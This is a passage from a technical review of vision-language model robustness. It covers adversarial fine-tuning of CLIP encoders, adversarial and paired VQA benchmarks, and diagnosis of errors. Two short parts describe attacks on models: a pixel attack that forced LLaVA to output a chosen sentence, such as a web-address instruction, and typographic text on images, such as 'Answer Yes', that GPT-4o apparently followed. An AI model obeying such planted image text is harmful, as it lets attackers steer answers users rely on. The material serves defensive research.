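Two of the six adversarially fine-tuned encoders used TeCoA and four used FARE. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduced FARE and compared it with the earlier TeCoA.

For each training image x, both methods search for a slightly altered copy z that does the most damage, then adjust the encoder to reduce that damage. No pixel value may change by more than ε, which is usually 2 or 4 steps on a 255-step scale.

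TeCoA trains on ImageNet's labels. If s<sub>k</sub>(z) is the similarity between the altered image and the text for class k, and y is the correct class, its loss is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{s_y(z)}}{\sum_k e^{s_k(z)}}$$

This trains the encoder to match even the altered picture to the right ImageNet class, but does nothing to preserve its behaviour on other classes or with other kinds of text. TeCoA's loss also depends only on the direction of the embedding, so training may change the embedding's length, which can disrupt a language model trained on the original features.

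FARE needs no labels. It uses the original encoder's output on the unaltered picture as the target:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Here φ is the encoder being trained and φ<sub>orig</sub> is the original, which stays fixed. If the loss reaches zero, the new encoder gives the same output as the original on ordinary pictures, and that output doesn't change when someone alters the pixels slightly. Developers can then swap it into an existing system without retraining the rest. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned for two passes through ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP.

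They also proved a limit on how far the similarity between an image and any text t can change:

$$|\Delta\cos|\le \min\!\left(\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|},\frac{2}{\|\phi(x)\|}\right)\big\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|$$

If both embeddings have a length of 10 and fine-tuning moves the image's embedding by 0.2, no similarity changes by more than 0.04. A change of 0.04 may be too small to affect a label, but in the earlier unicycle example it moved the correct photograph from first place to eighth.

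### Protection against pixel attacks

Schlarmann and colleagues put the fine-tuned encoders into LLaVA without changing its connector or language model. The table shows accuracy for the versions trained with an ε of 4 steps, on VQAv2 and TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. The attacks used the same ε.

| Encoder in LLaVA | VQAv2, ordinary | VQAv2, attacked | TextVQA, ordinary |
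|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.5 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| FARE | 68.3 | 30.5 | 27.6 |
| TeCoA | 63.2 | 31.7 | 20.7 |

In another test, the attacker tried to make LLaVA produce a chosen sentence, such as an instruction to visit a web address. This worked in all 150 attempts with ordinary CLIP and in none with either fine-tuned encoder.

Only the encoder changed, so it also explains the drop in performance on ordinary pictures. Accuracy fell proportionally more on questions about written text than on general questions. LLaVA also became worse at judging whether a named object was in a picture. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed objects and false alarms, fell from 84.5 to 76.3 with FARE and to 72.2 with TeCoA.

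*Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) achieved stronger protection with encoders trained against attacks on billions of web images. LLaVA's connector and language model were then trained to work with these encoders' features. Under attacks of the same size, the best model answered 49.28% of VQAv2 questions correctly, compared with 28.94% for FARE and 0.52% for CLIP.

Its encoder has about a billion parameters, three times as many as CLIP's, so size may account for part of the gain. It also lost more accuracy on some ordinary pictures, scoring 24.34% on TextVQA against 33.40% for FARE and 44.08% for CLIP. When Malik and colleagues combined the new encoder with ordinary CLIP, LLaVA recovered its performance on ordinary pictures but lost most of its protection against attacks, since an attacker could exploit the weaker encoder.

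### Why this need not help with unusual scenes

FARE trains an encoder to match CLIP's own embedding of each photograph, so it has no training signal that could correct CLIP's mistakes. If CLIP embeds a photograph of a swimming alligator close to the text "cliff", a perfect FARE encoder would also place it near "cliff" and keep it there under attack.

TeCoA uses the right labels, so it could fix some mistakes, but it trains the encoder only on ImageNet's training photographs and slightly altered copies of them. Photographing the alligator from another angle changes many pixels by far more than 4 steps, and neither method trains the encoder to treat the two photographs alike.

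Fine-tuning can also make an encoder worse at classifying ordinary pictures. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on these pictures in Schlarmann and colleagues' tests. The average covers 13 datasets other than ImageNet, including the two on the right. EuroSAT contains satellite images, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other depictions of ImageNet's objects.

| Encoder | ImageNet | Average of 13 others | EuroSAT | ImageNet-R |
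|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.9 | 73.1 | 62.6 | 87.9 |
| FARE, 2 steps | 74.2 | 67.0 | 25.4 | 85.5 |
| FARE, 4 steps | 70.4 | 61.1 | 18.3 | 80.2 |
| TeCoA, 2 steps | 80.2 | 60.0 | 26.1 | 80.1 |
| TeCoA, 4 steps | 75.2 | 54.2 | 22.5 | 74.3 |

A fine-tuned encoder's lower score on ImageNet-A may reflect a general loss of ability rather than a special weakness on difficult photographs. Jia and colleagues describe fine-tuning as amplifying natural adversarial vulnerabilities, partly because the fine-tuned encoders did about as well as ordinary CLIP on ImageNet. But the fine-tuning used ImageNet's training pictures, so it can keep ImageNet accuracy high while accuracy elsewhere falls. With TeCoA at 2 steps, ImageNet accuracy rose by 5.3 points while the average on the other datasets fell by 13.1.

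The loss varies widely by dataset. FARE at 2 steps lost 37 points on satellite images but only 2.4 on ImageNet-R, which is a natural shift. The loss also depends on the amount of fine-tuning, so an average over six fine-tuned encoders hides the difference between a mild version of FARE and a strong version of TeCoA.

One possible reason for the losses is that an encoder trained to ignore small pixel differences also ignores small differences that carry meaning. Malik and colleagues' results on corrupted COCO pictures are consistent with this. The researchers measured how much of its captioning score LLaVA lost between the mildest and most severe versions of each corruption.

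| Corruption | CLIP | FARE | Robust-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | 31% | 94% | 96% |
| Fog | 14% | 84% | 57% |
| Snow | 14% | 50% | 25% |
| Gaussian noise | 34% | 56% | 28% |
| JPEG compression | 11% | 8% | 2% |

Low contrast and fog shrink the differences between an object and its background, perhaps making them so small that the encoder has learned to ignore them. JPEG compression mostly adds small errors, which the same training should help the encoder ignore, and the fine-tuned encoders did better than CLIP on JPEG-compressed images. The fog result may also be relevant to the generated animals, because "foggy" appeared in 46% of the descriptions that most reliably fooled Zhu and colleagues' classifier.

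### Similarity judgements and retrieval

Adversarial fine-tuning does improve results on some ordinary pictures. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) uses NIGHTS, a dataset in which people saw a reference picture and chose which of two others looked more like it. The pictures are synthetic and differ in features such as pose, perspective, colour and the number of objects.

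The large CLIP model agreed with people's choices 81.7% of the time, compared with 87.2% after FARE and 89.1% after TeCoA. Three other CLIP encoders also improved. Croce and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes encoders rely more on shape and less on fine texture, as people do. TeCoA did worse than FARE on the 13 classification datasets, so ranking the two by classification accuracy would have given the wrong order for this task.

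The group also tested image-to-image retrieval. In one test, each system labelled a picture as safe or sexually explicit by finding its nearest neighbour in a labelled collection. Ordinary CLIP recognized 91.6% of explicit pictures and the FARE version 92.2%. When an attacker altered the pictures so that the system would label them safe, CLIP recognized 4.2% of them and the FARE version 75.0%. In searches for photographs of the same landmark, FARE greatly improved resistance to attack but slightly lowered performance on unaltered pictures.

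*Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) defends queries in text-to-image retrieval by applying FARE's idea to CLIP's text encoder, with altered characters in place of altered pixels. Its method, LEAF, tries a character change at several random positions in a sentence, picks the most damaging position, and then tries several characters there. It trains the encoder to give the altered sentence the embedding that the original encoder gave the unaltered one.

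The retrieval test used 1,000 COCO queries, with one or two characters changed in each to pull it towards an unrelated sentence. The fine-tuned versions combined a LEAF text encoder with a FARE image encoder. The table gives recall@1.

| Model | Unaltered query | One character changed | Two characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 49.1% | 37.3% | 30.7% |
| Same, fine-tuned | 48.7% | 45.1% | 40.2% |
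| OpenCLIP, ViT-g/14 | 60.6% | 47.9% | 37.5% |
| Same, fine-tuned | 56.0% | 52.3% | 48.7% |

The first column measures how well fine-tuned image encoders search ordinary photographs, which helps fill a gap in Jia and colleagues' tests. ViT-L/14 lost only 0.4 points, but the larger ViT-g/14 lost 4.7, so how much fine-tuning hurts retrieval depends on the model. The altered queries test resistance to chosen typing errors, not how either model ranks photographs of unusual scenes.

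### Segmentation and depth estimation

FARE's objective compares one vector per image, so it doesn't directly preserve the patch features that segmentation needs. In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) measured how a similar method affects tasks like segmentation. They fine-tuned the original DINO encoder with DeACL, which keeps the new encoder's output close to the old one's and pulls the embeddings of attacked images towards those of the unaltered ones.

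They then froze the encoder and trained a single layer for each task. One kind of attack was designed to move the encoder's features as far as possible, regardless of the task. The other directly targeted the final labels, outlines or distances. Each cell gives the result before and after fine-tuning.

| Test | Unaltered pictures | Attack on the features | Attack on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, accuracy | 94% → 91% | 1% → 73% | 0% → 2% |
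| ADE20k, mIoU | 27% → 24% | 1% → 14% | 1% → 1% |
| Cityscapes, mIoU | 45% → 36% | 6% → 31% | 6% → 3% |
| PASCAL VOC, mIoU | 56% → 51% | 6% → 30% | 0% → 2% |
| NYU depth, error (lower is better) | 0.61 → 0.68 | 1.28 → 0.92 | 1.79 → 1.71 |

Fine-tuning worsened every result on unaltered pictures. The segmentation score on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, fell by a fifth, while accuracy on CIFAR10 fell by only three points. Testing only on CIFAR10 would have underestimated the damage to street-scene segmentation.

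The fine-tuned encoder resisted attacks on its features but was barely more robust to task-specific attacks. These attacks could change pixels by up to 8 steps, twice the limit used in fine-tuning, so DeACL might do better against weaker ones. Kowalczuk and colleagues give the choice of data as another reason for the small gain. DeACL had worked better in earlier tests that used the same dataset for fine-tuning and evaluation. In their own tests, the clearest gain against a task-specific attack, from 0% to 23%, was on STL10, whose pictures come from ImageNet.

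Jia and colleagues also found that adversarial fine-tuning hurt, with adversarially fine-tuned CLIP doing worse than ordinary CLIP in most of their tests. But their work does not replicate the DINO experiment, because they used different encoders, fine-tuning methods and pictures. Kowalczuk and colleagues fine-tuned only the original DINO. They tested DINOv2 without fine-tuning, and it scored 83% on PASCAL VOC against DINO's 56%. A stronger encoder like DINOv2 could lose either more or less than DINO did from the same fine-tuning.

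## Visual question answering with paired images and adversarial questions

A wrong answer in VQA can come from a difficult picture, a difficult question or both. Jia and colleagues took existing pictures and had GPT-4o write questions about them, so their results don't separate these causes. Other researchers have built tests by choosing the picture and the question to go together. Some paid people to keep asking about a photograph until a model answered wrongly. Others looked for pairs of similar photographs and asked about the differences.

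### Questions written to defeat a model

Sheng, Singh and colleagues, in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021), built a test called AdVQA from unaltered COCO photographs. A paid worker looked at a photograph and typed questions to MoViE+MCAN, the model that had won the 2020 VQA Challenge, until it answered one wrongly or the worker had asked ten. Two other workers then checked that the answer was wrong and that the question was valid, meaning the image was necessary and sufficient to answer it. A third settled disagreements. Ten people then answered each question.

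Workers asked 208,932 questions, and the checkers confirmed 36% of them as failures. Workers needed an average of about five tries and three and a half minutes to find a confirmed failure. In one photograph, three models correctly answered that a cat did not look happy but miscounted the cartoon drawings on its tie.

The final test has 46,807 questions. A model's answer earns full credit if at least three of the ten people gave it, and partial credit if one or two did. The table compares accuracy on AdVQA with accuracy on VQA v2, the standard test at the time.

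| Model | VQA v2 | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.8% | 89.0% |
| MoViE+MCAN, the copy that workers questioned | 73.6% | 13.9% |
| MoViE+MCAN, trained again | 69.8% | 30.0% |
| UNITER-Large | 73.6% | 29.7% |
| M4C, which can read text in images | 67.7% | 36.6% |
| BERT, given only the question | 43.6% | 30.2% |

People agreed more on the answers to AdVQA questions than on those to VQA v2 questions, so vagueness does not explain why AdVQA is hard. The copy of the model that workers questioned still scored 13.9% because the ten people who answered each question sometimes disagreed, and some gave the same answer as the model. On a sample of questions where all ten agreed, it scored below 0.2%.

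A second copy of the same design, trained from scratch, scored 16 points higher, so some questions exploited quirks of the copy the workers had questioned. But models the workers never questioned also did very badly. Most did no better than BERT, which never received the image, or than a program that always gave the most common answer for each question type (31.9%).

Li, Lei and colleagues added retraining in *Adversarial VQA* (2021). Workers had up to five tries per photograph to find a question that a model, chosen at random from three, would answer wrongly. After each round, the group retrained the models on the new questions and started again with new photographs. Over three rounds, workers asked 243,000 questions about 37,900 images from the web, social media and films. They needed fewer than two tries on average, but unlike AdVQA's count, this one includes failures that other people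 had not confirmed.

UNITER-Base, one of the three models, scored 72.7% on VQA v2 and 18.8% on the new test. Training it on questions from all three rounds raised its score on the new test only to 24.1%. BUTD, an older model that workers had not tested their questions on, scored 19.7%, so the difficulty was not specific to the three models. When Li and colleagues removed the image, a version of UNITER-Base still scored about 18.6% on the new test, so the image had contributed almost nothing to its score there. On VQA v2, removing the image lowered the score by 27 points.

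Both tests use ordinary photographs, but workers chose the questions, and they soon learned what models were bad at. Questions with a number as the answer make up 36% of AdVQA and 12% of VQA v2. In *Adversarial VQA*, about 30% of a sample of questions involved counting and 15% involved reading text. A low score shows that a model can't count small objects or read a sign, but it is little evidence of whether unusual photographs cause more errors than typical ones.

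The models in these studies are now obsolete, so both sets of scores are mainly of historical interest. The method also requires a lot of paid work, which has to be repeated when models improve.

### Image pairs that CLIP confuses

*Eyes Wide Shut?* introduces MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns), a test built from pairs of images that CLIP encodes as nearly identical but DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions, does not. The pairs come from ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of web images. Each pair has a cosine similarity above 0.95 under CLIP and below 0.6 under DINOv2, using the ViT-L/14 version of both encoders. The DINOv2 threshold is meant to ensure that the images clearly differ, so the test excludes differences that DINOv2 also misses.

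The researchers then inspected the pairs for details CLIP had missed and wrote questions about them, such as which way a dog is facing. MMVP has 150 pairs and 300 questions. Models answer each question separately, and a pair counts as correct only if both answers are right, so random guessing between two options scores 25%.

The researchers gave the questions to GPT-4 and asked it to describe what they had in common. It proposed nine visual patterns:

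- orientation and direction
- presence of specific features
- state and condition
- quantity and count
- position and relation to other things
- colour and appearance
- structure and physical characteristics
- text
- viewpoint and perspective

People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. In late 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini answered both questions correctly in more than 25% of pairs, the rate expected from guessing, and GPT-4V was more than 50 points behind people. LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and the other models did worse than guessing, as happens when a model often gives the same answer for both pictures. The comparison slightly favours people because their score counts single questions rather than pairs. If each of their mistakes fell in a different pair, they would have got 91.4% of pairs right.

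The researchers also turned some of the questions into short descriptions and tested whether contrastive encoders could match two descriptions to two images, using 15 image pairs for each pattern. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 matched 19.3% of the pairs correctly, and the best of the ten encoders, a much larger model called DFN, matched 39.3%. Larger networks and more data clearly helped with only two patterns, colour and state. No encoder got more than 4 of the 15 orientation pairs right.

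*Eyes Wide Shut?* concludes that ImageNet accuracy is not a definitive guide to performance on these visual patterns. The two scores are more closely linked than this suggests, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the paper's ten encoders. As with DataComp's models, the encoders' shared training method (all ten are contrastive) and wide range of ImageNet accuracy (75.5% to 84.4%) both raise the correlation. Among the five encoders with at least 82% on ImageNet, the two rankings agree much less, and the best classifier comes fourth on the visual patterns.

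Later models do better on MMVP, although it is hard to say by how much. In *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*, Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. The existing methods scored between 51.5% and 69.4% on what the paper calls task accuracy, which could mean accuracy on single questions or on pairs.

Even the lowest figure is twice the guessing rate if the figures are for pairs, but it is close to guessing if they are for single questions. A model that answers a fraction a of single questions correctly must get both questions right in at least 2a − 1 of the pairs, so 69.4% of questions would mean between 38.8% and 69.4% of pairs. Even 38.8% is well above the scores of the open models from 2023.

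The MMVP paper presents its results as evidence that the encoder causes many of these errors, but a wrong answer alone can't show whether the encoder or the language model caused it.

### How NaturalBench pairs images and questions

MMVP's pairs show where CLIP fails, but people had to write each question. *NaturalBench* (2024) automates most of this work and adds a second question to each pair, mainly to stop models from doing well through language priors, which are common in VQA tests. In the first version of the VQA dataset, the answer to questions beginning "Do you see a..." was "yes" 87% of the time. In MME, a more recent test, the answer to questions about whether an artwork exists in the form of a painting is "yes" 97.5% of the time.

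To measure the problem, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on the questions and answers from half of each of six existing tests, without any images. On the other half, it did far better than chance and sometimes matched LLaVA-1.5, which had trained with the images. On NaturalBench, GPT-3.5 did no better than chance after the same procedure.

The researchers began with Flickr30K and searched for pairs of photographs and captions that CLIP and BLIP-2 failed to match correctly. For images i<sub>0</sub> and i<sub>1</sub> with captions t<sub>0</sub> and t<sub>1</sub>, and similarity S, a pair is a mismatch if

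$$\min\{S(i_0,t_0),\,S(i_1,t_1)\}<\max\{S(i_0,t_1),\,S(i_1,t_0)\}$$

A pair qualifies if at least one wrong combination of image and caption scores higher than at least one right one. For example, if both right combinations score 0.30, the pair qualifies if either image scores 0.31 with the other's caption. This search produced about 2,000 pairs, and people removed about 800 of them because one caption described both images.

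ChatGPT then received the two captions, without the images, and wrote two questions. The answer to the first had to be "yes" for one caption and "no" for the other, and the answers to the second had to be the reverse. Some questions offered options A and B instead of "yes" and "no". Two people looked at each image and chose one of the two possible answers or "unanswerable". The researchers kept a question only if both people chose the correct answer, and otherwise asked ChatGPT for a new one, up to three times. This check matters because captions leave out details. For example, ChatGPT asked whether a motorcyclist was wearing a red and white uniform, and the answer was "yes" for both photographs.

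The researchers repeated the process with DOCCI, a set of photographs with long captions. The English part of NaturalBench has 7,600 image-question combinations, in 1,900 groups of four. The filter selected pairs that two models failed to match with captions, rather than questions that a VQA model had answered wrongly, so the filtering is less direct than in ImageNet-A or AdVQA.

### Scoring one group

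Suppose that photograph A shows a woman holding an umbrella beside a child, and photograph B shows the child holding the umbrella. An invented group in NaturalBench's format could look like this:

| Question | Photograph A | Photograph B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the woman holding the umbrella? | Yes | No |
| 2. Is the child holding the umbrella? | No | Yes |

Let c<sub>A1</sub> be 1 if the model answers question 1 correctly for photograph A and 0 if it does not, and so on for the other three combinations. *NaturalBench* uses four measures:

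$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Accuracy}&=\tfrac14\,(c_{A1}+c_{A2}+c_{B1}+c_{B2})\\
\text{Question accuracy}&=\tfrac12\,(c_{A1}c_{B1}+c_{A2}c_{B2})\\
\text{Image accuracy}&=\tfrac12\,(c_{A1}c_{A2}+c_{B1}c_{B2})\\
\text{Group accuracy}&=c_{A1}\,c_{A2}\,c_{B1}\,c_{B2}
\end{aligned}$$

Question accuracy gives credit for answering one question correctly for both photographs. Image accuracy gives credit for answering both questions correctly for one photograph. Group accuracy requires all four answers to be right. The final scores are averages over all groups.

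A model that ignores the image and always gives the same answer to the same question gets each question right for exactly one of the two photographs, as happens when two images have identical features. Its accuracy is therefore 50%, and its question accuracy and group accuracy are both zero.

| Answers | Accuracy | Question accuracy | Image accuracy | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to everything | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
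| "Yes" to question 1, "no" to question 2 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Three right, one wrong | 75% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Random guessing, on average | 50% | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |

The second row shows the answers a model might give from a language prior, if it has learned that adults usually hold the umbrella. Both answers are right for photograph A and both are wrong for photograph B, so image accuracy can seem reasonably good even though the model ignored the photographs.

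Random guessing gets each answer right half the time, so it gets all four right with probability (1/2)<sup>4</sup>, or 6.25%.

### Results on NaturalBench

A separate group of three people took the test. The original paper covered models up to 2024, and its updated results include two from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3.

| | Accuracy | Question accuracy | Image accuracy | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
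| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 95.0% | 92.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 68.9% | 39.6% | 44.6% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72B | 79.9% | 61.3% | 64.0% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 66.4% | 39.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 67.5% | 68.8% | 47.3% |
| o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 75.0% | 55.1% |

Models look much worse on group accuracy than on accuracy for single answers. For example, o3 is 11 points behind people on single answers but 37 points behind on groups. Its group accuracy of 55.1% doesn't mean that it gets nearly half of its answers wrong.

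If a model's mistakes were independent, its group accuracy would be its accuracy raised to the fourth power. For o3 this gives 55.0%, almost exactly the measured figure. For LLaVA-1.5 it gives 22.5%, well above the measured 14.8%. LLaVA-1.5 probably falls short because it repeats answers. Answering "yes" to a question for both photographs produces one mistake per question, which spreads the mistakes over more groups than chance would.

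The researchers tested this bias directly. They took the probabilities that a model assigned to the two possible answers, a<sub>0</sub> and a<sub>1</sub>, for question q about image i, and chose a<sub>0</sub> if

$$P(a_0\mid q,i)-P(a_1\mid q,i)>\tau$$

Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for photograph A and "no" for photograph B, and a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B. With τ at its usual value of zero, the model answers "yes" both times. Raising τ to 0.6 changes the answer for B to "no", because the difference between the probabilities of "yes" and "no" is 0.8 for A but 0.4 for B.

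The researchers adjusted τ separately for each group so that the model gave each answer twice. GPT-4o's group accuracy rose from 40.5% to 75.6%, and LLaVA-1.5's rose from 14.4% to 49.7%. Part of this gain comes from knowing that each answer occurs twice, which leaves only six possible arrangements and would raise a random guesser's score from 6.25% to 16.7%. The rest suggests that models often respond to the difference between the photographs, but not strongly enough to change their answer. The adjustment is useful only for diagnosis, because a real user asks about one photograph.

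Newer open models have not clearly improved. Gu, Leong and colleagues (2026) tested 11 of them on NaturalBench in *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs*. They report joint accuracy, which requires two linked answers to be right and is therefore closer to question or image accuracy than to group accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.7% | 61.1% |
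| Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.0% | 57.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 79.8% | 62.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 71.4% | 49.7% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 74.8% | 54.5% |

InternVL3-8B matches the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL with about a ninth of the parameters. But Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 score lower than the versions before them. This may be because the newer models respond differently to the prompts, not because they recognize less in the images. All of these models are far smaller than the leading systems of late 2026, which researchers have tested on other questions that people find easy.

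### Edited pairs and visual illusions

Researchers can now have a model edit a photograph instead of searching for a similar one. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected 345 misleading pictures from the internet for *BLINK-Twice*. In one, a man stands in front of a tree whose leaves look like his hair. In another, a dog hides a man's face, so he seems to be wearing a dog mask.

For some of these pictures, the group had GPT-4o create a counterpart with the opposite answer. For example, if two hands only appear to be holding a hamburger and the question is whether they are, the edited picture shows them holding a real one. GPT-4o produced 243 edited pictures, and people kept 103 of them. The test has 896 questions, usually one with the answer "no" and one with the answer "yes" for each picture.

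| Model | "No" questions | "Yes" questions | Image accuracy | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.9% | 60.0% | 47.0% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o | 61.6% | 52.3% | 35.1% | 19.8% |
| o1 | 71.0% | 50.3% | 39.2% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.3% | 38.0% | 26.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.0% | 13.4% | 8.5% | 3.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best group accuracy of the 20 models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than random guessing. Claude's low score on "yes" questions suggests that it usually answered "no", so we can learn little from its group accuracy about which illusions it could interpret. Ye and colleagues also report "question accuracy", but it is close to the average of the first two columns and isn't comparable to NaturalBench's measure of the same name.

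These scores are less precise than NaturalBench's. Each group needs an edited picture, so there can't be many more than 100 groups, and Gemini's 26.9% could easily be off by eight or nine points. The edited pictures also aren't natural, and some of the pictures used to test GPT-4o were its own edits.

The original natural pictures may be hard for people too, because Ye's group chose ones that mislead at first glance. *MVI-Bench* (2025), which compares ordinary images with misleading ones, includes a human baseline. On one of its six kinds of misleading image, people's accuracy fell from 100% to 98.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 90.5% to 67.6% and GPT-4o's from 90.5% to 74.3%. Misleading images can therefore be much harder for models than for people, though this doesn't show that the images in BLINK-Twice are.

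Ye and colleagues showed the models each picture a second time before asking for an answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Qwen2-VL-72B improved noticeably, while GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B gained little.

### Answers that change when the picture barely does

A model that answers a question correctly may get it wrong if the picture shifts slightly. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a NaturalBench photograph contained two monarch butterflies. The model answered "yes", but it answered "no" when they shifted the picture two pixels to the left and wrapped the lost columns around to the right.

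They made 27 altered versions of each picture by shifting, padding, cropping, shrinking or rotating it, or by writing text on it. They switched off random sampling so a model would always give the same answer to the same input. The table shows the share of NaturalBench items where at least one change of each kind altered the answer. The figures for GPT-4o and Gemini cover the first 560 items.

| Change | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
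|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift of up to 16 pixels | 17% | 19% | 17% |
| Padding or cropping by up to 16 pixels | 17% | 18% | 17% |
| Shrinking to 90% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Rotation by 30 degrees | 17% | 15% | 16% |
| Text written on the picture | 25% | 92% | 41% |
| Any of the 27 changes | 36% | 93% | 49% |

The 93% for GPT-4o is misleading as a measure of how harmless changes affect the model, because nearly all of it comes from the added text. Some of that text was an instruction, such as "Answer 'Yes'" or to reply "I don't know", and GPT-4o may have followed it. Following such text is a security problem and a form of typographic interference, but it differs from failing to recognize a slightly shifted picture. Rotation is not always harmless either, since it can change the right answer to a question about direction.

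The shifts are the clearest evidence of instability. Any one shift changes an answer less often than the table suggests, about 6% of the time for Qwen and 8% for GPT-4o. But group accuracy depends on four answers, and if each had an independent 8% chance of changing, a small shift would change at least one answer in about 28% of groups. Average scores might barely change, because some wrong answers would become right, but a single failed group is weak evidence that a model can't interpret those photographs.

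Rosenfeld and colleagues also reworded the questions and translated them into 11 languages. For 43% of the items, Qwen gave the same answer after every change to the picture, wording or language. It was right on 91% of these items, compared with 78.7% overall, which implies about 69% on the rest. Stable answers are therefore more reliable, but the 9% that were wrong are better candidates for natural adversarial examples than errors that disappear when the picture moves by two pixels.

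## Separating encoder errors from language-model errors

A wrong answer doesn't show which part of the model failed, even if it stays wrong when the picture shifts or the wording changes. Suppose a model says that a left-facing dog is facing right. The encoder may have given both directions almost the same features, the connector may have dropped the difference, or the language model may have received the difference but failed to use it. A better encoder would help only in the first case.

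Once the encoder or the connector loses a detail, no later component can recover it from the picture. For a fixed question with correct answer y about picture x,

$$I(y;x)\ \ge\ I(y;E(x))\ \ge\ I(y;P(E(x)))$$

where E is the encoder, P is the connector, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If researchers can read the right answer from the connector's output, neither the encoder nor the connector lost it.

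Four experiments help to locate an error.

| Experiment | What stays the same | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Probe the encoder | The encoder, without its language model | Whether the features reveal the answer |
| Swap encoders | Language model and training data | How much the encoder affects the score |
| Swap language models | Encoder and training data | How much the language model affects the score |
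| Remove the image | The whole model | How much of the score comes from the words alone |

### Probing the features

Probes can predict facts such as which of two objects is closer from frozen features, just as linear probes are used to test classification. If a probe predicts a fact accurately on new pictures, the features contain that fact.

A probe can also score well by luck. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) therefore compares probes of 14 frozen encoders with a reference built by retraining each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers. The researchers marked a probe's score on the real answers only if it beat 95% of its scores on the shuffled ones. They warn that a score near the reference doesn't prove the information is absent, because their probes used averaged features.

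A failed probe can wrongly suggest that a model has lost information. *When Depth Is Better Told Than Shown* (2026) tracked depth information through the language model of Qwen3-VL. A linear probe's average error rose from 0.074 at the first layer to 0.907 at the last, but a small neural network reading the same last layer had an error of only 0.074. The last layer still contained the depth information, in a form that a linear probe could not read.

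Researchers can test the connector by comparing features before and after it. Li, Tang and colleagues, in *Lost in Embeddings*, look at whether each image keeps the same nearest neighbours. If N<sub>k</sub>(x) is the set of k images closest to x before the connector and N′<sub>k</sub>(x) is the set after it, the share kept is

$$\frac{|N_k(x)\cap N'_k(x)|}{k}$$

A low share suggests loss but does not prove it. A connector that stretches the features along some directions changes which images are close together, but the language model could in principle undo the stretching.

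### MMVP's evidence against the encoder

"Eyes Wide Shut?" introduced MMVP, the test built from image pairs that CLIP confuses. The paper argues that CLIP causes many of the errors of the multimodal models built on it. Part of its evidence is a correlation between CLIP's scores and a multimodal model's scores across the nine visual patterns.

| Model | Correlation with CLIP over nine patterns |
|---|---|
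| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.87 |
| Bard | 0.79 |
| Gemini | 0.72 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.71 |
| GPT-4V | 0.31 |

LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP use CLIP's encoder, so they could have inherited its weaknesses. But with only nine patterns, a correlation of 0.71 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Bard's correlation is higher than InstructBLIP's, although Google had not disclosed Bard's encoder. Some patterns, such as orientation, may be hard for every model, which would produce a correlation even between models that share no components.

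The researchers also swapped the order of the two answer options. GPT-4V's score barely changed, from 38.7% to 40.3%, which they took as evidence that the encoder was at fault. The result makes a bias toward the first or second option an unlikely explanation, but a language model that ignored the picture and chose the more familiar answer would also be unaffected by the order.

Their experiment with DINOv2 is better evidence because it changes the visual features. They added CLIP's and DINOv2's features together in different proportions and trained a LLaVA model on each mixture.

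| Share of DINOv2 | MMVP pairs correct | Score for following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.5% | 81.8 |
| 50% | 12.0% | 78.6 |
| 75% | 18.7% | 75.8 |
| 100% | 13.4% | 68.5 |

The MMVP score more than tripled from 5.5% at the best mixture, but the model became worse at following instructions. All of these MMVP scores are still below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model could have improved just by giving the same answer for both pictures less often. The gain therefore doesn't prove that the model recognized more.

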